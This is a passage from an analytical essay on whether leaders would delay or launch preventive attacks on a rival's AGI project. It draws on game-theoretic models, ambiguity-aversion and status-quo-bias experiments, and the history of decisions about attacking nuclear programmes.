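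If her intelligence is worse than this, neither side can settle on a fixed course. If she never attacked without evidence, the rival would build. If she always attacked, the rival would gain nothing by building, and she would have no reason to attack. Bas and Coe note that in Debs and Monteiro's 2010 work, each side may therefore choose at random. With these numbers, an attack without evidence is worthwhile once the chance that the rival has built exceeds 0.2/0.45, or 44%. At that threshold, 56% of such attacks would hit a rival that had built nothing.

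Uncertainty in this game causes mistaken wars and little useful delay. Power has only one chance to shift, so a leader who waits then faces a finished project. MAIM needs something close to the transparent case, in which each side sees what the other is doing and rarely has to carry out its threat of sabotage.

### How a rival can shorten the window

A rival can use the delay to protect its project, which makes waiting less valuable to the attacker. In the last section's two-period model, with $L = 1{,}000$, $p = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, waiting had an expected loss of 165, against 220 for attacking at once. That assumed a late attack would work as often as an early one, six times in ten. If the rival uses the interval to spread the work over more sites, and a late attack then works only four times in ten, the expected loss from waiting rises to 219, almost as high as for attacking at once.

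The rival could also disperse its project less widely and work faster. If $h$ rises to 0.3 and a late attack works 45% of the time, waiting leads to a loss of 227, and the leader should have attacked at the start.

Secrecy and dispersal can slow the rival's work, and a hurried expansion is easier to notice, so a rival that expected the leader to wait forever would have no reason to take these measures. The leader shortens her own window when the rival expects her to wait now and attack later, which is what the argument for delay recommends. Fear of attack may not stop the work either. In Bas and Coe's 2016 model, as long as the two sides have no deal, the rival invests whenever it can, even though it knows she may attack, because what she offers before it has the weapon is always worth less to it than what it could demand afterwards.

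She could try to avoid the problem by declaring that she will attack early. The declaration may deter the rival from building if she can see its decision to build, but otherwise it gives the rival another reason to hide.

### Inspections and agreements

A rival that is behind schedule, or has no dangerous project at all, wants the leader to know. But the leader can't rely on the rival's word, because a rival close to success would also claim to be far from it. Bas and Coe find that inspections can convince the leader if they are thorough enough to verify what the rival reports. A rival making slow progress may need to open its sites to prevent an attack, while one making fast progress does better to open them later or never.

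In the 2016 model, proof that the programme is still in its first stage resets the leader's suspicion to zero. With the slow last stage, her suspicion is 52% after four silent years, and an inspection that provided this proof would remove it. But the rival goes on investing, and a year later her suspicion is back at 18%. The inspection lets her wait longer, but the two sides have to repeat it to extend the delay again. Refusing an inspection would be informative only if innocent rivals had little reason to refuse, and an innocent rival may not want to show a possible attacker where its important sites are.

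An agreement to stop the work would be worth more. Bas and Coe also find that states make such deals early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. The leader can back a late deal with the threat of immediate conflict, but an early one only with sanctions. The late deal has to be more generous, though, so a rival that expects to get it will refuse the early one and carry on. The leader's willingness to wait can therefore undermine the early, less generous deal as well as the attack.

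*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* reports that better monitoring, or measures that delay a programme, may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that a leader with better intelligence feels able to wait longer, which gives the rival more time to get lucky. A freeze like the one in the last section therefore has a further drawback if it makes starting a project more attractive. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, which would require more of both sides than monitoring does.

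### RAND's models of the AGI race

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND game theorists Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model AI directly. They define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs. In their model, two countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost $R$, which represents catastrophes such as losing control of the system.

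Let $G$ be how much more AGI is worth to the country that gets it first than to the other, and $x$ the chance that a country keeping to the baseline still wins against one that accelerates. Each country accelerates whatever the other does if

$$(0.5 - x)\,G > R.$$

If $G$ is 80 and $x$ is 0.3, the left side is 16. With a shared cost of 10, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the title. With a shared cost of 30, both can keep to the baseline, but each still accelerates if it expects the other to.

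In a second version, the countries invest round after round until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI progress along the way. Restraint is easier in this version when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In the example with a shared cost of 10, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds when the ordinary returns are at least 0.67 higher at the baseline pace than from accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, they must be at least 6 higher.

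Neither version lets a country choose to attack. The shared cost can include great-power conflict, but only as a fixed loss that comes with acceleration. Both versions therefore omit the risk of attack as a reason for restraint. With a shared cost of 10, a country gains 6 by accelerating while the other does not. If accelerating also brought a 10% chance of an attack that would reduce its payoff by 70, it would lose 1 on average and would hold back. The risk of attack could also make the race worse, by giving the leading country a reason to hurry through the period in which it is vulnerable.

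The model also assumes that both countries know all the payoffs and odds, so a leader in the model can't learn anything by waiting, and her rival has no private information to hide. Abraham and colleagues list private information, differing perceptions and changing odds of AGI among future extensions. They also argue that countries can sustain cooperation only if each can verify what the other is doing.

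Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players that can take hostile action against each other. In his first game, each side's best policy is to sabotage the other, even though cooperation would bring the highest growth. He then adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared risks that accumulate, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

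If sabotage is the best policy whatever the rival does, a leader has no reason to wait for information about the rival. This seriously challenges the argument for delay, at least for small attacks. But whether sabotage is always best depends on the payoffs, which a leader doesn't know if she is unsure whether AGI would be decisive.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

The nuclear models fit AI worst in how they treat uncertainty about what the technology would do. Their players are unsure whether or when the rival will get the weapon, but they know what effect it would have. Bas and Coe consider an unknown technology only briefly. They argue that most new technologies have modest military effects, so states that don't know what is coming next have little reason for preventive war.

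Take two evenly matched states that both lack AGI, with the same costs of war and discount factor as before. In Bas and Coe's model, war then requires an expected shift in the chance of victory of at least 6.7 percentage points a year against one of them. Suppose that the rival has a 20% chance a year of getting AGI, that the leader's own state has no chance, and that the rival's AGI would cut the leader's chance of victory from 50% to 5%. The expected shift is 9 points, which is enough to make war possible. If there is only a one in ten chance that AGI would have this effect, and otherwise it would have none, the expected shift is 0.9 points and war makes no sense. War would also make no sense if both states were equally likely to get AGI first and would gain equally from it.

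This is the best formal support for the claim that speculative power restrains leaders. It does not apply to a leader who feels sure of what AGI will do, and many people who write about a race to AGI feel sure.

Inspection reveals less about an AI project than about a nuclear one. A nuclear inspector who finds no enriched uranium has learned something about how close the rival is to a bomb. The builders of an AI system may not know what its successor will be able to do, so an inspector may not be able to find out from them. An inspection could still establish how large a project is and perhaps how fast it is growing.

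Deterrence may also be weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. In Debs and Monteiro's game, the cost of the investment helps deter the rival. But firms build AI because they expect to sell it, so the investment may pay for itself even if it brings no military power. If the cost is zero, the formula implies that the leader must detect every project to deter the rival. A real rival would also fear the damage from an attack, which restores some deterrence, but a government that gave up AI would lose far more civilian income than one that gave up a bomb.

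A programme with a hard first stage and a quick last one resembles what people fear from self-improving AI. If they are right about the speed, the leader's suspicion may stay low until it is too late. In Bas and Coe's models, however, power shifts as soon as the rival succeeds, whereas Mueller and Fearon expect a lag between the arrival of AGI and the shift in power.

In the models, a war also settles the dispute permanently, and the winner takes everything. But an attack on AI sites in a nuclear-armed country would at best delay the project. Bas and Coe say that limited attacks could be added to the models without changing the reasons for fighting, but that such attacks might have to be repeated. After the first attack, the rival would know that the leader was no longer willing to wait, and would rebuild with that in mind.

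## Unknown odds: theories of ambiguity aversion and the experiments that test them

The models so far assume that the leader has a definite probability that the rival's project is decisive, such as 30%. Her advisers are more likely to give her a range, and to disagree about it. Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have collected evidence that many people avoid bets with unknown odds. Holding back is also such a bet, because the leader's loss if she leaves the project alone depends on the probability that her advisers dispute. An aversion to unknown odds therefore won't necessarily keep her from going to war over a disputed danger.

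### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion the player doesn't know. When offered \$100 for a correct bet on one color, most people choose red over black. When offered the same prize for a bet on two colors, most choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow".

No estimate of the urn's contents supports both choices, though each looks sensible. Someone who prefers red to black must think red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies the opposite, since yellow wins either way. In both popular bets, the player knows the odds, which are one in three for red and two in three for "black or yellow".

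This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. It conflicts with the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a rational person acts as if she had assigned a probability to every event. Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms in such cases, and that their choices are deliberate and follow a simple rule. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) surveys the models that economists have since developed from his urn problems. Two of these models imply opposite choices for a leader who is considering an attack.

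### The most alarmed adviser and the most sceptical one

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, describe a person who has a whole set of plausible probabilities and judges each option by the least favourable of them. Applied to losses, their rule is to choose the option $a$ with the smallest value of

$$\max_{p}\; E_p[\text{loss from } a],$$

where $p$ runs over the plausible probabilities. This worst-case rule explains the choices in Ellsberg's game. At worst there are no black balls at all, while red always has one chance in three.

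Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, also allows for several plausible probabilities but doesn't assume that a person can always rank two options. If one option is better under some of the probabilities and worse under others, she has no preference between them. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that she leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every plausible probability. A player would therefore keep whichever ticket she already held, black or red.

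To apply the two rules to the leader's decision, let $L = 1{,}000$, $C = 100$ and $s = 0.6$, as before, but let $p$ lie anywhere between 0.05 and 0.5. Suppose first that she must either attack now or never attack.

| Chance that the project is decisive | Expected loss, attack | Expected loss, never attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 120 | 50 |
| 1/6 | 167 | 167 |
| 0.3 | 220 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 500 |

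The worst expected loss is 300 if she attacks and 500 if she doesn't, so under the worst-case rule she attacks. Under the inertia rule she stays at peace, because an attack is better only if $p$ is above one in six, and some plausible values are lower.

With these figures, a leader who follows the worst-case rule attacks when the most alarmed adviser she finds credible puts the chance above one in six. A leader who follows the inertia rule attacks only when even the most sceptical credible adviser puts it above that. The worst-case leader therefore needs intelligence that rules out the high estimates before she can safely leave the project alone, while the inertia leader needs intelligence that rules out the low ones before she will attack.

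Under the inertia rule, ambiguity about the rival's project restrains a leader because peace is the status quo, not simply because she dislikes ambiguity. Suppose instead that her government had adopted the policy that MAIM describes and was already sabotaging the rival's project. Sabotage would then be the status quo, and she would call it off only if stopping were better under every plausible probability. Stopping is not better at every $p$ from 0.05 to 0.5, so the same uncertainty that would have kept her from starting the sabotage would lead her to continue it.

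### Unknown costs of war

The argument for delay and the calculation above both assume that the cost of war is certain. If $C$ can instead lie anywhere from 50 to 600, the worst expected loss from attacking rises to $600 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 1{,}000 = 800$, against 500 for never attacking, so the worst-case leader also holds back. She switches from attacking to holding back once the highest plausible cost exceeds 300.

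Ambiguity aversion explains only part of this change. The range from 50 to 600 has a midpoint of 325, so someone who averaged over it would also have become much less willing to attack. The effect of ambiguity aversion is easier to see if high values of $C$ are possible but unlikely, so that $C$ averages 150. With $p$ at its midpoint of 0.275, the expected loss is 260 from attacking and 275 from never attacking, so a leader who goes by averages would attack and only the worst-case leader would hold back.

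Doubts about whether the attack would work have a similar effect. If $C$ is 100 again but the chance of success could be as low as 10%, the worst expected loss from attacking is 550, and she doesn't attack.

The worst expected loss is different from the worst possible loss. If the attack fails and the project is decisive, the leader suffers both the war and the rival's victory, a loss of 1,100, while the worst possible loss from doing nothing is 1,000. A leader who considered only the worst possible loss, and not its probability, would therefore never launch an attack that might fail. People who say that a leader should "prepare for the worst" often don't specify which loss they mean, but in this example a leader who minimizes the worst expected loss attacks, and one who minimizes the worst possible loss does not.

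She may also be able to wait and attack later. In the two-period model, if a decisive project has a known 10% chance of getting out of reach in the meantime, waiting has a worst expected loss of 275, slightly less than the 300 for attacking at once. If that chance could be as high as 50%, the worst expected loss from waiting rises to 375, and the worst-case leader attacks immediately. Not knowing how long an attack will remain possible therefore counts against delay, at least for such a leader.

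In these theories, ambiguity aversion favours delay in fewer cases than people usually claim. It does so when the unknown odds concern the war, including its chance of success, or when inaction is the default. When the unknown odds concern the rival's project or how long the window for attack will last, it is a reason to attack sooner. Leaders may not behave this way, and experimental results begin to differ from the theories' predictions once people stand to lose something.

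### Unknown odds of losing

Ellsberg's players could only win, whereas a leader who must choose between a war and a rival's possible supremacy stands to lose either way. In *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) used one method to measure attitudes to unknown odds for gains, losses and bets that mixed the two, at several levels of likelihood. Participants showed the familiar aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but with losses or lower likelihoods they were mostly neutral or preferred the unknown odds. In the mixed bets, among participants who had a preference, the only statistically significant result was a preference for unknown odds when there was on average a 10% chance of winning €10 and a 90% chance of losing €10.

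Other experiments differ in the details. Kocher and colleagues cite an overview by Trautmann and Gijs van de Kuilen in which whether people avoid or seek ambiguity depends on both likelihood and the prospect of loss. In *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015) report two experiments with bets on stock index movements, which have no official odds. Their subjects avoided ambiguity when facing likely gains or unlikely losses, and sought it when facing unlikely gains or likely losses.

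The largest sample comes from *Off the charts* (2018), in which l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues tested almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country and much weaker aversion for losses. Unlike many earlier researchers, they saw little sign that people seek ambiguity when they may lose. Individuals also differed widely in ways the researchers could not explain, so it is risky to predict a particular head of government's attitude from any average.

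These results weaken the assumption that leaders will be averse to ambiguity at all, but they don't necessarily weaken the prediction that leaders will wait. If unknown odds concern the rival's project, someone who *likes* them is the one who leaves it alone. To see this, let the leader judge each option by a weighted average of its best and worst expected losses, a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed. With $C$ fixed at 100, attacking ranges from 120 to 300 and never attacking from 50 to 500. If the worst case has weight $\alpha$, she attacks when

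$$120 + 180\alpha < 50 + 450\alpha,$$

or whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.26. An even-handed leader, with $\alpha$ at one half, attacks. Only someone who gives the hopeful end of the range nearly three times the weight of the fearful end stays at peace. Such a leader may look cautious from outside, but she is betting that the rival's project will come to nothing.

If Baillon and Bleichrodt's pattern holds, a leader would be more prone to this optimism when she thinks the loss is probable, and less prone when she thinks it is unlikely. She may think a decisive rival project and a nuclear war are both unlikely. Aversion to ambiguity about unlikely losses would then make her more afraid of both attacking and waiting, with no clear effect on her choice.

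### Keeping to the present course

Under the inertia rule, a leader who has no preference between two options stays where she is. Status quo bias is stronger, since it can keep people on the present course even when they would have picked something else in a fresh choice. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave people hypothetical decisions that either listed the options neutrally or presented one of them as the existing arrangement. More people chose an option when it was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found the bias in university staff's real choices of health plans and retirement programmes.

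*Revisiting status quo bias* reports a preregistered replication, in which the researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. They tested four of the original scenarios on American participants recruited online, 311 in one experiment and 316 in another, and found strong support for the bias in three, including one about dividing a budget. The effect seems real, though it doesn't appear in every decision.

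Launching an attack, unlike changing a budget, causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. *Reluctance to vaccinate* (Ritov and Baron, 1990) compared the harm people cause with the harm they allow. Subjects imagined that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill, and subjects stated the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. A parent who only wanted the child to survive should accept anything below 10 in 10,000. Most subjects gave a figure well below 9, and many would have refused a vaccine that killed 5 in 10,000 or fewer, even though refusing would leave the child at least twice as likely to die.

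This preference for harmful omissions over less harmful acts is called *omission bias*. A leader who had it to the same degree might attack only when the expected benefit was at least twice the harm. In the example with $L = 1{,}000$, she would then attack when the chance of a decisive project reached 33%, rather than 17%. At $L = 10{,}000$, this threshold would rise only from 1.7% to 3.3%, so a leader who believed her state's survival was at stake would still attack on slight evidence.

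Another part of the study is closer to the problem of unknown odds. Ritov and Baron told some subjects that the vaccine could kill only children in a certain risk group, and that no test was available to show who belonged to it. The overall chance of death stayed the same, but the subjects became even more reluctant to vaccinate. Assuming that their own child was in the group did not explain the change. When the risk group was for death from the flu instead, their reluctance did not change.

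Missing information about the harm from acting therefore made participants less willing to act, but missing information about the harm from not acting did not make them more willing. This asymmetry is good evidence for the argument for delay, and neither of the two formal rules predicts it without extra assumptions. A leader who reacted the same way would worry more about not knowing at what point the rival would retaliate with nuclear weapons than about not knowing whether the project was decisive.

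Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, dispute whether the vaccination studies show any general preference for inaction. Asch, Baron and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the laboratory in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*. They sent 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had printed articles for and against whooping cough vaccination. Parents who did not vaccinate were more likely to show omission bias. But they were also more likely to think the vaccine more dangerous than the disease, and a survey of one magazine's readers can't show which came first.

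Unlike most experimental subjects, a head of government also has a duty to the people her decision affects. Ritov and Baron have reported elsewhere that people favour acting over not acting when they see the decision maker as responsible for those affected. Voters would hold a leader responsible for a rival's victory that she could have prevented, so omission bias may protect her from blame much less than it protects a parent in a questionnaire.

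### Politicians and security officials

Most of these subjects were students or members of the public. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with non-politicians on similar decision tasks. The politicians were at least as prone to common errors. They more often kept to policies presented as the status quo and were more inclined to continue with a failing course after investing in it. The wording of the options also strongly affected their willingness to take risks.

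The result on the status quo suggests that politicians will tend to delay a first attack, but the result on failing courses suggests that they may also be slow to stop once they have begun. As Bas and Coe noted, a limited attack might have to be repeated, and what a leader had already put into the first would push her towards another. Predicting that she will hesitate at the start is therefore little help in predicting how long she will continue.

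Researchers disagree about how much politicians differ from other people. *In a league of their own* cites Sheffer and colleagues among those who find mostly similarities, and the political scientist Alex Mintz and his colleagues among those who find mostly differences. Still, there is no good reason to assume that experience in office removes the bias towards the status quo.

Analysts who brief a leader must also decide whether to express their uncertainty in words or numbers. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments in which national security professionals read assessments of the odds, given either in vague words or as numbers, and then judged proposed actions. Participants were less willing to support risky actions, and more interested in gathering further information, when the assessments used numbers.

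This result contradicts a simple version of the argument for delay, which holds that vagueness about the odds makes people hesitate and so predicts that replacing vague words with definite numbers would make them bolder. Readers may interpret vague words as odds that suit the plan they already favour, but think more about how often the plan would fail when they see a number. This finding would be hard to apply in an AI crisis, because honest analysts would have trouble defending any single number. They could give a range, but the comparison of words with numbers doesn't show how a range would affect the decision.

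Friedman and colleagues also found that giving numbers made participants more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, especially those who were worst at the task. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later tested 1,894 national security officials and found serious flaws in how they judge uncertainty. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

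Overconfidence is a problem for every prediction based on ambiguity. A leader who feels sure that the project is decisive isn't weighing a range of probabilities from 0.05 to 0.5, even if a careful analyst would say she should. Her aversion to unknown odds, or her taste for them, then has little effect because she doesn't think the odds are unknown.

### Fighting over a future decline

The opposing argument, that states will not wait, relies on the commitment problem, which researchers have recreated on a small scale in the laboratory. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, studies pairs of players who repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. Players in many other games cooperate more when they expect to meet again, but in Tingley's model a higher chance of meeting again makes conflict more likely, because a player who is about to lose strength would suffer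 the effects over more rounds.

The earlier bargaining example works the same way. The longer the future, the more the leader loses when the rival breaks its promise. Peace is better for her over one year, the options are equal over two years, and over three years war brings her 210 and peace 180.

Tingley's experiments broadly support the prediction that the prospect of a longer future can make bargaining fail. In *Bargaining in the shadow of a commitment problem*, Reed, Clark and colleagues (2016) also randomly assigned subjects to bargain with or without a commitment problem, to measure how it affected their bargaining.

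Experiments of this kind show that a commitment problem can matter to real people as well as to the rational players of a model. But the players are told how their strength will change, whereas a leader who fears a rival's AI project faces a decline that is disputed. Combining the commitment problem with this uncertainty would require an experiment in which the players did not know whether the rival's strength would rise at all.

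### The case that biases favour hawks

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon argued in a 2007 magazine article that psychological biases make leaders more hawkish, although a preference for the status quo and a reluctance to do harm might seem to favour peace. After the article caused some controversy, they expanded the argument in *Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009), concluding that almost all the biases psychologists had recently documented favour hawkish decisions in a conflict. *Hawkish Biases and the Interdisciplinary Study of Conflict Decision-Making* (Renshon and Kahneman, 2017) defines "hawkish" as a tendency towards suspicion, hostility and aggression during a conflict, and towards less trust and cooperation when the two sides could resolve it.

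One of the biases is overconfidence about one's own strength and control over events. Suppose an attack on the rival's project has a 30% chance of success, but the leader believes the chance is 60%. With $L = 1{,}000$ and $C = 100$, she will attack whenever she thinks the project has more than a 17% chance of being decisive, though she should require 33%. Her overconfidence exactly cancels the caution that omission bias would have added in the earlier example.

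Other biases affect how the leader sees the rival. People tend to attribute an opponent's behaviour to its character and underrate the pressures on it, so a rival that hides its computing sites for fear of attack may seem to be hiding a plan for domination. People also value a proposal less when it comes from the other side. Kahneman and Renshon cite an experiment in which Israeli Jews rated an Israeli peace plan lower when they believed Palestinians had written it. The leader could likewise distrust an offer of inspections, even if the inspections would give her the information she wanted.

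Kahneman and Renshon also point out that people take risks to avoid a certain loss. Most would rather accept a 90% chance of losing \$1,000 than lose \$890 for certain, although the gamble loses \$900 on average. In a war that is going badly, this encourages leaders to fight on in the hope of escaping defeat.

Before a war, the same bias can favour either waiting or attacking. If the leader sees the costs of an attack as a certain loss and the rival's project as a mere possibility (premises 1 and 2 of the argument for delay), waiting is the gamble, and the bias favours it. If she is convinced that the rival will win unless she attacks, doing nothing is the certain loss, and the bias favours war as the gamble that might avoid it. Sheffer and colleagues found that wording strongly affects politicians' attitudes to risk, so an adviser could change the leader's decision by describing the same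 situation in the other way, without offering new evidence about the project.

The hawkish-bias argument is weaker for a first attack in peacetime than for a dispute that has already turned violent, because status quo bias and omission bias both favour restraint before the first attack. Counting the biases on each side also doesn't show which is strongest. But the argument refutes the idea that psychology as a whole favours delay. The argument's most relevant part is probably overconfidence, because it can remove the feeling of uncertainty that the case for delay depends on.

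### Asking people whether they would attack

Nobody appears to have published a full-scale experiment on support for attacking a rival's AI facilities, but two informal pilot studies are posted on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* recruited 42 people from the forum's Telegram channel. About half of them imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly, and that China would give the system control of its armed forces within days or weeks. They read that no further reliable intelligence would arrive in time, and that the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with all available capabilities.

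Of the 21 people who read the scenario, about eight (38%) authorised the strike. With so few participants, the true figure for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Most refused, although the scenario gave them almost no reason to wait. It ruled out further information, the window would close within weeks, and every adviser agreed. Their refusal can't have come from the option value of waiting, so they may have feared the war, doubted the advisers or objected to striking first on moral grounds.

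*Mikko's Shortform* describes a similar test on 40 Americans, in which 90% of conservatives and 20% of liberals authorised the strike. The two groups hardly differed in their support for international cooperation on AI. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but a gap of 70 points is hard to explain by chance alone, and it suggests that political outlook may matter more than any general attitude to unknown odds.

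A larger survey of Americans on force in general shows a similar but narrower division. In June 2026 the Reagan Institute (2026) asked whether the United States is better off acting decisively before threats grow larger or showing restraint because decisive action can create bigger problems. Respondents split 46% for decisive action and 49% for restraint, with 66% of Democrats choosing restraint and 64% of Republicans choosing decisive action. The question does not mention a rival, a weapon or an AI project, and it is much easier to agree with a general principle than to order a war.

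### From small stakes to war

The experiments are most useful for testing general claims. The results on losses are a counterexample to the claim that people avoid unknown odds, even though the losses were only €10. Random assignment also lets researchers identify a cause, which historians can rarely do because they can't rerun a crisis with the intelligence report worded differently. When Friedman and colleagues changed only how they expressed the odds, they could attribute the change in support to that difference.

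The experiments are much less useful for estimating how strong an effect would be. The vaccination study doesn't imply that a president would demand twice the expected benefit before attacking; the factor of two above only illustrates what such a bias would do. Large stakes may make a leader think harder and make fewer errors, but they may also frighten her, tire her or make her cling to the first plan she is offered. Volunteers answering a questionnaire don't have to live through the retaliation if they authorise a strike, or live under the rival if they refuse.

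Most subjects also decide alone and within minutes, while a leader has months, a staff and opponents at home who will use her decision against her. Advisers can correct one another's mistakes, but they can also share them, especially if the leader chose them because they agree with her. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's data on health plans and pensions come from decisions with real consequences, and Sheffer and colleagues tested people who hold office, but the stakes in both studies were far lower than those of a war.

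Researchers could test the central claim about ambiguity more directly without raising the stakes. They could present security officials with the same AI crisis scenario and vary at random whether the disputed odds concern the rival's project or the rival's retaliation. They could also vary whether sabotage is already under way, and offer a third option of waiting for a report that might come too late. If officials chose to wait regardless of which odds were disputed, ambiguity aversion as the worst-case rule describes it could not be the reason.

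## Nuclear programmes that leaders decided not to attack

Since the 1940s, several governments have had to decide whether to attack a rival's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. Their decisions are the closest historical evidence of how a leader might treat a rival's AI project, because the weapon did not yet exist, it would change the balance of power, and attacking might become far more dangerous once it was built. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare what officials believed with what happened later.

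Nuclear programmes differ most from AI projects in how much is known about what the technology would do. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone that one bomb could destroy a city, but nobody has that kind of evidence about the effects of AGI.

Leaders knew what the bomb did to a city, but they did not know what a nuclear-armed rival would do with it. The rival might invade its neighbours, frighten them into obedience or become more careful. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019), an article on American grand strategy, argues that scholars still understand much less than they should about how nuclear weapons shape world politics. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes a continuing dispute among scholars over whether the spread of the bomb makes nuclear war more likely or promotes peace. It cites a study of more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, which found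 that nuclear-armed states were no better than others at blackmailing opponents. So people disagreed about the stakes of nuclear programmes too, though over a narrower range than for AGI.

### How often states have attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. In a later survey that runs to about 2012, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times that states targeted such facilities or materials, in German-occupied Norway, Iraq, Iran and Syria.

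Most of these attacks happened during wars that had started for other reasons. The exceptions were two surprise Israeli raids, on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and Syria's al-Kibar reactor in 2007, and American-led strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998. (Israel and the United States attacked Iranian facilities in 2025, after the survey.) Fuhrmann also lists cases in which governments seriously considered an attack and did not carry it out:

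| Government | Target | Period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | early 1960s |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s |
| India | Pakistan | 1982, 1984, 1986–87 |
| Pakistan | India | 1984 |
| South Korea | North Korea | 1991 |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 |

Governments that considered attacking a nuclear programme when they were not already at war dropped the idea more often than they acted on it. The exact ratio means little, because some governments probably considered attacks and left no record, and the table omits programmes that nobody thought of attacking, such as Britain's. The count also doesn't show why leaders held back.

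Fuhrmann and Kreps tried to explain the pattern statistically. They find that states were more likely to attack a programme, or consider attacking it, if they had fought its owner before, if the owner was highly autocratic and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. They also challenge the view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks, and conclude that states will accept grave consequences if they think a rival's bomb threatens them seriously enough. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran this analysis with the original data and code, and got the same estimate for the effect of past conflict. This confirms the calculation, but doesn't test whether the result would hold under other reasonable methods.

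The argument for delay depends on costs deterring states. The study partly explains whether a state considers an attack at all, and leaders may only begin to weigh the costs once they are considering one. Fear of war could therefore still decide whether they attack. Fuhrmann himself writes that American officials refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because they thought the military costs were too high, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant.

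The statistics also cover only targets without nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so the study cannot show how much the fear of nuclear retaliation would restrain either government from attacking the other's AI project.

### Waiting and accepting

A government that doesn't attack may be waiting to learn more, or it may have decided that it can tolerate the rival's weapon. The option value of waiting explains restraint only in the first case.

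In the two-period model, suppose that the loss $L$ from the rival's success is 150 instead of 1,000, while an attack still costs 100 and has a 60% chance of working. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of at most 90, which is less than its cost. The leader would not attack even if she knew for certain that the rival would succeed. No report could change her mind, so she has no reason to wait for one, although she may appear to be waiting.

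To show that a government was waiting to decide whether to attack, a historian needs evidence that it wanted particular information and that some findings would have led it to attack. Continued spying isn't enough evidence, because governments also spy on weapons they have decided to tolerate.

### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In their analysis of AGI, Burdette and Demelash argue that a state with such a monopoly is the more likely attacker, but the United States let its monopoly end without going to war.

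The military historian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread in the United States after 1945. But it clashed with a powerful national ideal of never striking first, so leaders who favoured it were often cryptic about it.

By 1950 American leaders had little doubt that the danger was growing. The Soviet Union had tested a bomb in August 1949, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that drafted NSC-68, a secret statement of American strategy. According to the chapter *NSC-68* in the book *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than it had been the previous autumn. His team expected the Soviet Union to be able to do serious damage to the United States within about four years.

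They still rejected preventive war. The document argued that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, had likewise judged that the United States could not win a war just by dropping atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities.

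The United States was by far the stronger nuclear power at the time, with nearly 300 atomic bombs in June 1950. The Soviet Union could reach American territory only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships. But Western Europe was vulnerable to the Soviet army, so the United States could not limit the damage from a war just by protecting its own cities.

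Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly proposed in August 1950 that the United States should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace, and the government disowned his remarks. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered privately whether the Soviet build-up might one day oblige the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. He told reporters in August 1954 that preventive war had become impossible because it would leave cities in ruins.

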